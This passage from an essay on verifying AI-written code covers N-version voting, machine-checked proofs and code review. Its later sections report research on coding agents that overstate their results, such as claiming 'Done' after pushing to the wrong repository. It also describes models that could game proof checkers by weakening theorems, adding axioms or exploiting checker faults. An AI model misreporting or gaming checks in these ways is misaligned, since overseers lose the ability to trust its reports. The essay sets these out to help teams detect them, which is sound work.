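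### The circle mistake

Most of the overlap came from two of the 15 conditions. Both require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, called the minimum enclosing circle. Many agents instead computed the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, in which case the circumscribed circle is larger, sometimes much larger.

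For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The circumscribed circle, which passes through all three points, has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that mistakenly uses the circumscribed circle reports that they don't.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one doesn't seem to have that cause. The specification is clear enough in asking whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle". The agents appear to have used a familiar formula that works for many triangles, just as some of the students remembered only one of the two angles.

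A smaller group of failures did come from the specification. Two other conditions test whether an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is an input. The glossary allows programmers to measure the angle in either direction because the result will supposedly be the same. But the specification also requires them to compare numbers to only six significant digits, so the direction can matter. If ε is 3, the two limits are about 0.141593 and 6.14159. An angle of 0.141591 is below the first limit, so the condition is true. Measured the other way, the same angle is about 6.141594, which equals the second limit to six digits, so the condition is false.

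Knight and Leveson had written their specification with great care, and they had believed that none of the faults shared by several programs involved an ambiguity in it. But the specification had been inconsistent about how to measure the angle since the 1980s. The programs that measured it one way count as wrong only because the reference program happened to measure it the other way.

### What the vote gained

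Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three programs failed. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed.

They call this the strongest evidence so far in favour of N-version programming with agents. However, the averages depend heavily on one of the 48 programs, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 each. Most of the fall in the average comes from groups outvoting that one program, because the other two members rarely share its mistakes.

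The other fact is the shared mistake. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs share one mistake that makes them fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote goes wrong on those inputs if the group contains at least two of the 18. The number of such groups, in a calculation that Ron and colleagues did not make, is:

(153 pairs × 30 other programs) + 816 groups entirely from the 18 = 5,406

If these 5,406 groups fail on the 419 inputs and the others never fail, the average is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or about 130.96. One shared mistake would therefore account for nearly all the failures that remained after voting. If two of the other programs both fail on ten more inputs, 46 more groups fail, and the calculation gives exactly the published figures of 429 coincident failures, 11,844 groups without a failure and an average of 130.99.

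Voting did little to reduce errors from this mistake. A program picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of containing it, and a random group of three has a 31.3 percent chance of including at least two programs that do, which makes the majority wrong. If more than half of the programs had shared the mistake, voting would have made the wrong answer more likely.

Grouping programs in threes reduced failures more for the students' programs than for the agents'. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give the students' average failure rate as 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about a seventeenth as high. The agents' rate fell only to a third. The students' programs were individually worse than the agents', but their mistakes were more varied. According to Bishop, no fault occurred in more than 4 of the 27 programs.

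A system can also stop or ask for help when its programs disagree, as the Gothenburg signals did. The table extends the calculation to such systems. It assumes that the 18 programs give the same wrong answer on the 419 inputs and that the other 30 are right.

| Arrangement | Chance that it returns the wrong answer on those inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 37.5% |
| Majority of five | 26.6% |
| Majority of three | 31.3% |
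| Two programs, stop if they differ | 13.6% |
| Three programs, stop if any differs | 4.7% |

Running two programs and stopping when their answers differ is safer here than letting five programs vote. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups where the vote is wrong, the third program has the right answer but is outvoted.

### Combining different models

A single specification isn't enough to show how common such overlap is. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems with twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for earlier models, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

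Reliability here is the share of cases in which a program or group passed every test for a problem. It averaged 0.88 for single programs, and majority voting raised it to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. The researchers also calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the programs had failed independently. The table shows how much of that gain groups of three achieved.

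| What the group had in common | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference, even when the models were asked for an unconventional solution. Overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a team would most want an independent check.

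Counting failure patterns can also make programs look more varied than they are. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

No pair of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' data, all 11 of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests then completed the million inputs without a failure. A team using only Codex would have gained nothing from voting, but it could not have learned this from 200 tests.

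Nogueira and colleagues used small or fairly old models, so their exact scores won't hold for the best models of late 2026. Encouragingly, they found that stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models. But repeated attempts by one strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs, so asking the same model five times is a poor substitute for asking different ones.

### When several versions are worth the cost

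Agents have made extra versions easy to write, but running them together in a finished system multiplies the computing needed and adds a voting program that must also be correct. Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, so it decided against separate software versions for its 777.

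Most teams are therefore better off using several versions during development, comparing them, investigating the differences, and shipping one program. This works well for a small, important function that has only one right output for each input and whose inputs a tool can generate in large numbers, such as a tax calculation, a file converter or an access rule. It is a poor fit for a user interface, because two good designs will differ in many places. Calculations with fractions need an agreed tolerance, or rounding will cause many false alarms.

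The number of inputs matters as much as the number of programs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, but only about a 2 percent chance of passing 10,000. Working out 10,000 correct answers by hand would be impractical, but with a comparison, a person has to check only the inputs on which the programs differ. Hundreds of differences may have one cause, so the team should investigate one, correct whatever was wrong and run the comparison again.

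The first version should come from the best model available, and the second from a different developer's model. If one agent asks about an unclear part of the specification, every agent should receive the answer, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Otherwise the programs will differ over something the team has already settled.

Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In the launch example, 816 groups of three agree on the wrong answer. Gaps in the specification also affect every version. If nobody wrote down that certain records must never be deleted, three programs may all delete them. AI reviewers have a related weakness, since they may be wrong about the same things as the model that wrote the code.

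Disagreement between versions is more informative than agreement, because at least one program must be wrong or the specification must allow more than one answer. The second explanation is common in code that has already passed its tests. In a German experiment that Bishop describes, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor. When the researchers compared the three programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. None of the seven misreadings occurred in all three programs, and five occurred in only one.

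Agents given only the English description of the octal function, for example, might disagree about "-17" and "100000", the inputs used earlier to distinguish its four readings. A tool that tried random strings of digits and signs would find both. A majority vote would choose the most common assumption among the agents, without any evidence of what the user wants. The team should ask the user, add the answer to the specification and keep the input as a test.

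## Asking for a machine-checked proof

Running tests and comparing versions check only the inputs that somebody tries, and there are usually too many to try them all. A 16-byte file can have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different contents, and a computer testing a billion of them per second for a century would cover roughly one in 10²⁰. A proof can cover every input because it is based on what the inputs have in common and doesn't require running the program on each one.

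Until recently, machine-checked proofs took so much work that few projects outside research attempted them. With language models, they take much less work. A team can now ask an agent for a proof along with the code, and then has to work out what the proof guarantees.

### Extracting a program from a proof

The deductive systems of 1969 extracted a program from a proof that every input has an acceptable output. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger gave the method its best-known form in 1980, in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*. Their system pairs each statement it still has to prove with the output that would be right if that statement were true.

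A small example is finding the larger of two numbers, a and b. The specification is that for every a and b there is a z such that:

(z = a ∨ z = b) ∧ z ≥ a ∧ z ≥ b

| Step | Still to prove | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The whole specification | z, still unknown |
| Try z = a | a ≥ b | a |
| Try z = b | b ≥ a | b |
| Combine the two attempts | Nothing | if a ≥ b then a, otherwise b |

Trying z = a reduces the specification to a ≥ b, because a = a and a ≥ a are always true. Similarly, trying z = b reduces it to b ≥ a. Neither inequality holds for every pair of numbers, but at least one holds for any given pair, so the two attempts together prove the theorem. The program has to test which case applies, so the proof's division into cases becomes an "if".

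Repetition in the program comes from mathematical induction in the proof. To find the largest number in a list, the system first handles a list with one item. For a longer list, it may assume that it has the right answer, m, for the list without its first item. The answer for the whole list is then the larger of m and the first item. In the program, the assumption becomes a function's call to itself on the shorter list. Each call shortens the list, so the program must stop.

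Systems of this kind derived short programs, such as ones that sort a list. In the 1990s NASA's Amphion proved useful in a narrow domain, assembling programs for planetary scientists from an existing library of astronomical routines. Larger programs remained too hard to derive, mainly because the number of possible proofs to search grew so quickly with proof length. If a prover can choose among ten inferences at every point, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, and the early provers had little guidance in choosing among them. Induction made the search harder, because it often works only for a more general statement than the one in the specification, and the prover had to find that statement. Someone also had to supply formal facts about every kind of data the program used.

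Other researchers had a person write the program first and prove it correct afterwards. The proof of a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. If a loop reads a list of numbers and keeps the largest in m, the invariant is that m is the largest number read so far. This is true after the first number and stays true after each new one, so when no numbers remain, m is the largest in the list. A tool can check this reasoning, but for decades a person usually had to supply the invariant.

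### The 1979 objection

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs would not give people good reason to trust real software. Published proofs in mathematics often contain mistakes, they noted. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose serious mistakes. Proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would examine them this way. They added that the specifications of real systems are also long and untidy, and that programs keep changing and would have to be proved again and again.

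Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, dismissed the article as a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. A more useful reply is that a proof checker can verify the proof so that people don't have to read it. The checker applies the same rules to line 100,000 as to line 1. Thousands of people rely on the same checker for different proofs, so it gets the shared scrutiny that no single program proof would. A team can also rerun it after every change and repair only the parts of the proof that fail.

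The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme case. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Claude's proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Six checkers accept it, though nobody can explain why it works. The hypothesis is proved even though its proof went through none of the social process that De Millo and colleagues described.

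The statement of the hypothesis, however, has been through that process. It is short, and mathematicians have discussed it for more than 160 years. A program's specification is usually new, longer and familiar to only a few people. This part of the 1979 objection holds up better, and it also applies to some mathematics. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The checkers could not detect the mismatch because they do not compare the theorem in a file with the one in the paper.

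### The cost of proof and Kleppmann's prediction

The standard example of a verified system is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that in 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, needed about eight times as many lines of proof as of compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

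*lf-lean*, a report by the formal-methods company Theorem, gives a median of about 2,558 verified lines of code per person-year across landmark projects. At that rate, a 100,000-line program would take about 39 person-years. Dafny reduces the work by using automatic solvers, but when the solver fails, users often still have to write invariants and other hints.

Kleppmann attributed the rarity of verification to economics. For most systems, bugs were expected to cost less than proving that there were none, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. In December 2025, he predicted that language models would reverse this. He thought writing proofs suited models especially well because the checker rejects any invented step and the model can try again. If the proof succeeds, engineers might no longer need to look at the code. The hard part would then be defining the specification, which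 he considered much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Claude Code completing many complex proof steps alone, though at the time it still needed an expert to guide it and manage its work. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, wrote a proof by hand in July 2025, which took four person-weeks. A year later it estimated that agents could do more than 95 percent of the same proof and reduce the human time to less than a week.

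### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest test of the prediction so far began with checks that open-source developers already had. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs fuzzers on widely used libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that receives generated data and passes it to the library. The test fails if the program crashes or violates an assertion, so nobody has to work out the right output for each input.

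Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem turned such tests into theorems about 123 libraries. The theorems cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The method has four steps:

1. A compiler turns the library and its entry point into a program for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.
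2. The researchers express the fuzz test as a property of the compiled program. For every input under 64 MB, it must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof language formerly called Coq.
4. Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the labor saved, since a model can write far more lines than a person would need,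 but nobody would have attempted a project of this size by hand.

A theorem of this kind is false if the program has a relevant bug, so trying to prove it exposes bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory reserved for them.

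The theorem only rules out crashes, which is much weaker than showing that these libraries are correct. An XML reader that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it. GenProg's patches passed weak tests by deleting features, and a patch could make a no-crash theorem true in the same way, so the patched library still needs tests of what it is supposed to do. A proof about the patched library also doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

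The proofs apply only to the chosen entry points, running on one thread with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical description of Linux and RISC-V. Most people run these libraries on other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The proofs also don't cover hardware faults, interference between threads, or libraries that a program loads while running. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, the specifications for targets it could not prove, and previously unreleased trusted components, so outsiders can check part of the work.

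The project also proved some stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. That description could be wrong, so the researchers tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

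### One definition of correctness for many programs

No-crash theorems are easy to specify because every program needs the same one. Theorem applied a similar idea to a more demanding property. When somebody translates, speeds up or reorganises a program, the new version should normally behave like the old one. A person can define this relationship between the two versions once, and a tool can then generate the exact theorem for each program, so people review one generator instead of a specification for every program.

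Theorem tried this on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, by having models translate its 1,276 statements into Lean. For each statement, a tool called rocq-dove generated a theorem that any valid translation had to satisfy. The model wrote the Lean version, another tool converted it back into Rocq, and the model then had to prove the converted version equivalent to the original.

The definition of "equivalent" deserved more attention than any single translation, because a mistake in it could have made all 1,276 proofs worthless. A natural definition is that two things are equivalent if one can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This works for data, but it makes all true statements equivalent, because a proof of one can always stand in for a proof of another. "1 = 1" would then count as a correct translation of "this compiler has no bugs", provided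 that the compiler had none. Theorem therefore also required the parts of each statement to correspond.

Models translated and proved 1,237 statements, or 97 percent, without help. The other 39 were six very hard statements and 33 that they blocked. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the 33. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 person-years. The 15 hours don't include building the generator, which is worthwhile only if it is used many times.

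The models succeeded partly because they could work in small pieces. More than 90 percent of the statements depend on earlier ones, some on as many as 61. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, it never succeeded with more than nine dependencies. Theorem instead gave the model the finished translations of the earlier statements, so it had only one new statement to translate. The proof checker ensured that the pieces fitted together. The proofs took 215,000 lines for 25,000 lines of Lean.

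The approach suits modernising old software, as long as people want to keep the old behaviour. It would also preserve the old program's bugs. A new feature has no earlier version to match, so somebody still has to specify it.

### Bugs found by trying to prove there are none

To prove a definite claim, a person has to consider cases that a general reading can skip. Category Labs gives several examples from the Monad blockchain. In one, Monad's software settles the order of transactions before executing them, so when it accepts a transaction, it can check only what the sender's balance was three blocks earlier. The sender may have spent the money since, so the design reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees. The theorem is that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee when its turn comes. If a sender could not, the blockchain would stop.

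In the first draft, the software checked the reserve only for the sender of a transaction. But some accounts run code when another account calls them. Bob could send a transaction that called Alice's account and emptied it, and Alice then could not pay the fee for her next transaction, which the network had already accepted. Category Labs found this bug in 2025 while formalising the design. In June 2026 it gave the same draft to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed the bug but found another that was perhaps more subtle.

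The company had already proved the theorem for a mathematical model of the design when a later bug, in the code itself, crashed a node on its test network. The node crashed because a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The programmers had not accounted for a recent change in how the software reads balances while it executes transactions in parallel. The proof was still valid, but the model it covered didn't include parallel execution. Claude reviewed the code repeatedly without finding the bug. Given a formal specification of the faulty function, it first produced a mistaken outline of a proof, then found the bug when the engineers asked for a counterexample, an input for which the function violates the specification.

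A third case came from proving C++ code directly. A function combined two 32-byte values stored next to each other, and it reached the second by reading past the end of the first. The bytes were in the right place, but C++ forbids this kind of access, and a compiler may assume that it never happens. Category Labs wrote a small program with the same fault to show the consequences. The program stored 123, overwrote it with 0 through the same kind of access, and still returned 123. Claude had missed the fault when it reviewed the original file, although it was explicitly asked to look for faults of this kind.

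Category Labs, which has invested heavily in proofs, ran only a few trials and considers its sample too small for firm conclusions. Its results also show that review without proofs is improving. Claude Opus 4.6 found one design bug only when it attempted a proof, while Opus 4.8 found the same bug by reading, though the newer model may have seen earlier discussions of the bug in its training data.

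Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) says these were asking an agent to review the code and asking it to attempt an informal proof, without a checker. Anthropic asked Claude to prove that programs in the safe part of the Rust language can't misuse memory. Claude returned dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. The fault had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

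The two reports conflict less than they seem to. In both, a model found bugs after someone gave it a precise claim and asked it to look for where the claim fails. A formal specification makes the claim more precise, but finding the bug doesn't always require a finished proof. A formal proof matters more when the model finds no bugs, because anyone can run a checker on it, whereas an informal argument that the code is correct is only the model's opinion.

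Category Labs' agents sometimes spent days trying to prove a false statement, then found a counterexample immediately when asked for one. Category Labs therefore asks for a counterexample before it asks for a proof.

### When the proof describes a different program

Proofs have become easier to produce, but people still disagree about whether engineers can stop reading code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that models find real bugs when they formalise code. But they point out that a checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that those definitions describe the real program or that the theorem is what anybody wanted. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it has an interest in this point, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other researchers.

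When an AI model writes a mathematical version of a program, the result is an interpretation and may not match the code. In work on the benchmark SysMoBench, Claude was asked for a formal model of the part of Etcd, a distributed database, that keeps its copies consistent. It produced something very close to the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A formal model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes in a set, while the real program overwrote them. Formal models written by leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

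A team can test a formal model against the program before proving anything about it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython's C code into Lean, line by line. Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent had to approve the work. The copies reproduce the way C's unsigned arithmetic wraps around. By November 2026, the project had covered 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

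Another approach is to prove something about the compiled program itself, as Anthropic and Theorem did. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip chose x86 because it is widely used, although its instructions are much harder to describe than RISC-V's.

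Google DeepMind used the approach on the encryption behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about compiled ARM code. The proved properties include authentication and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proof rests on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. A mistake in those lines could invalidate the result, and they are three times as long as seL4's C code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the compiled program was a test harness for conversations between two people, not the whole of Signal's library.

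Unverified code next to a verified part can also be wrong. The core algorithms of the cryptographic library libcrux are verified, but in late 2025 its maintainers fixed a fault that produced wrong hashes on some ARM processors. The fault was in a hand-written substitute for a processor instruction, and the proofs assumed that the substitute worked correctly. A user who had read only that the library was "formally verified" would not have known that the proofs didn't cover this code.

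No description of a machine removes the problem entirely. The philosopher James Fetzer pointed out in 1988 that a proof concerns an abstract machine, while programs run on physical ones. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, which the usual mathematical descriptions of memory don't allow for.

### Hidden assumptions and faulty checkers

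A theorem can be vacuous, just as a specification can. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The model's Lean version made x a natural number (0, 1, 2, ...). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable.

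In another study that Tolmach and Klaus describe, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. A model rewarded whenever a proof succeeds may also learn to weaken the statement, because that is often easier than finding the bug.

An agent can also add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs legitimately use a few standard axioms. But an agent that can't prove that a function is correct could declare as an axiom that it is, and the checker would accept the rest of the proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so anyone who looks can easily find the added one. Theorem's grader in the textbook project checked for this automatically and rejected any proof that relied on unsupported assumptions or changed the theorem.

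Kleppmann argued that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because the checker is small and has itself been verified. That is reasonable for the kernel, the part that checks proofs, but people also rely on the software around it. Lean files can run code while Lean processes them, and they can define new notation, so a familiar-looking formula may not have its usual meaning. ACL2, an older proof system, has an optional mode that trusts outside code, and in that mode it can be made to accept that 1 + 1 = 3.

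Kernels have faults too. A contradiction implies every statement, so a single fault that lets someone prove a contradiction also lets them "prove" any program correct. The developers of Agda, another proof system, have recorded dozens of such faults in its public issue tracker. A person is unlikely to run into one by accident, but an agent that keeps trying until something passes is more likely to, much as GenProg's random edits found holes in test harnesses.

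Proofs are still worth using despite this, but they need more careful checking. A team can export the finished proof and run it through a second, separately written checker on a clean machine. It should also compare the theorem with a copy the agent could not edit and allow only a short list of axioms. These steps take little work compared with finding the proof. With them in place, a fault in the checker is a much smaller risk than a theorem that doesn't mean what the team thinks it means.

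### What to read when an agent delivers a proof

Nobody needs to read 600,000 lines of proof, but someone has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses, its assumptions and the description of the program. Suppose an agent returns the octal function with a checked proof of this theorem:

*If s is an octal numeral with value v, and v is at most 32,767, then EvalOctal(s) = v.*

The theorem covers "132" and every other valid number up to the limit. But it doesn't restrict the result for any other string, so a function that returned 7 for "hello" would satisfy it. The user wanted −1 for invalid strings and for numbers that are too large, so the theorem has to cover both cases.

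The next thing to read is the definition of "octal numeral". If it doesn't allow blanks around the number, the proof doesn't cover " 132". If a mistake in the definition excludes every string, the theorem is vacuous. A quick safeguard is to have the agent prove that "132" is an octal numeral with value 90, and to prove some less obvious cases too. As with any specification, trying a few wrong programs shows whether the theorem is too weak.

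The engineer should also check the proof's assumptions. Some are conditions stated in the theorem, such as "v is at most 32,767", and the engineer should ask whether real callers will satisfy them. Others are axioms, which the theorem doesn't state, so the engineer needs the checker's list of them. An axiom that a particular library function reads digits correctly may be acceptable if the team has tested that function well, but someone should have decided to accept it.

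The description of the program is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose the agent corrects the theorem and adds a line to the function that returns −1 whenever the running total exceeds 32,767. It proves the theorem for a version in Lean, where integers can be any size, and that version correctly returns −1 for "200132". But the team ships a version in C with 16-bit integers that wrap around. The total can never exceed 32,767 there, so the new line has no effect and the function still returns 90. The proof is valid and the theorem is the right one, but they are about a different program from the one shipped. A single test of the shipped function on "200132" would reveal this, which is a good reason to keep running tests on verified code.

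GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, is built around this kind of reading. The team agrees on what the software should do before the agent starts. The verifier Verus then checks the agent's proof. Before merging the code, people read a "receipt" instead of every line. Tests cover whatever the proof can't.

The engineers who approve the theorem need to know enough Lean or Rocq to judge it. Category Labs considers this a realistic goal even for people who could never write the proofs themselves. If nobody on the team can judge the theorem, asking the agent for a proof may still be worthwhile because searching for one can reveal bugs.

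## Reviewing code with people and with other models

Tests and proofs check a program against what someone has written down. A reader can also compare it with what they know about its users, its surroundings and the rest of the code, so they can find problems that nobody thought to check for.

For example, the Pascal program that Rich and Waters wrote for the octal function expects every string to end with a special marker character. The loops that skip blanks and read digits stop only when they reach a character they can't use. If a caller passed a string of digits without the marker, the program could read past the end of the string into whatever came next in memory. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because ordinary test strings have the marker, and a proof could assume that it is there. A reviewer reading the loop can ask which part of the system guarantees the marker, and what should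 happen if it is missing.

Tests don't catch needless complexity. An octal function with a separate branch for each length of number could always return the right value and still waste hours whenever somebody had to change it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which about 77 percent of the issues reviewers found, such as poor documentation or a clumsy design, concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change, while only 23 percent concerned wrong behaviour.

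### Formal inspections

Michael Fagan developed formal code inspection at IBM in the 1970s. A small team reads the code in advance, then meets to go through it while one member explains it aloud. A moderator keeps the meeting focused on finding defects. The author fixes them afterwards, and the moderator checks the fixes.

In 2008 Capers Jones found that formal inspections discovered 60 to 65 percent of defects, compared with around 30 percent for most forms of testing, according to LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026). Even formal inspections therefore missed more than a third of the defects. The teams doing these inspections prepared, met and followed a procedure. In most reviews today, one colleague reads the changed lines on a screen between other tasks, so such a review may not find as many defects.

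The inspection team could also ask the author why they wrote the code that way. With a coding agent, the reviewer depends on whatever explanation the agent gives.

### Explaining the assumptions

Rich and Waters wanted an automatic programming system to explain what it had done, why, and what assumptions it had added. They also wanted it to give advice, for example by pointing out when a slightly looser requirement would allow a much faster algorithm.

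For the octal function, an explanation of this kind might include these points:

- A minus sign makes the string invalid, because −1 already means that there is no number.
- The string must end with the marker, and the function doesn't check for it.
- Numbers above 32,767 overflow. Returning −1 for them would take one extra check.

A user who can't read Pascal could still object to the first or third point, and the programmer who writes the calling code could deal with the second.

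Coding agents now write a summary when they finish, but it usually focuses on what they changed and which checks they ran. A summary such as "Added octal parsing, all tests pass" could be true without mentioning any of the assumptions behind the code, so reviewers have to ask for those separately.

### How accurate agents' reports are

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs of what the agents had done. In 162 reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims.

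They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. About 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) stayed as it was. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, which made the reports more convincing.

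*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure, with descriptions that clearly didn't match the code in only 1.7 percent of 23,247 pull requests. But it measured mismatches with an automatic score based on signs such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed. When checked against human judgements, the score caught only 55 percent of the mismatches. It also can't detect a description that names the right files but wrongly claims that the change works. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) has the same limitation. It found agents' descriptions at least as similar to their code as human descriptions were, but a description can be similar to the code and still be inaccurate.

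The errors look more like overconfidence than concealment. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small jobs with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Even so, inaccurate reports remain a common complaint. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 cases in which developers corrected an agent or objected to its work, and 22.6 percent involved a misleading report. The overall rate of such cases fell over time, but the share involving misleading reports grew.

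An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked final reports against logs for agents that were building or improving other agents. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs.

A second model can check a report before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and a procedure based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It detected 87 percent of the false claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were false. When they only asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it detected 60 percent. A team should keep the log, because the model needs it for this check.

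### How well people judge machine-written changes

Reviewers can't always tell whether code is right by reading it. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018), 35 professional developers judged 189 patches written by eight repair tools, including GenProg. Five developers judged each patch. They could see the faulty code, the failing tests and the correct patch by the project's developers, and had to decide whether the tool's patch was equivalent to the correct one.

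| Measure of agreement | Patches | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same verdict | 118 | 62% |
| Everyone who gave a verdict agreed, ignoring "I don't know" | 155 | 82% |
| Most of the five gave the same verdict | 187 | 99% |

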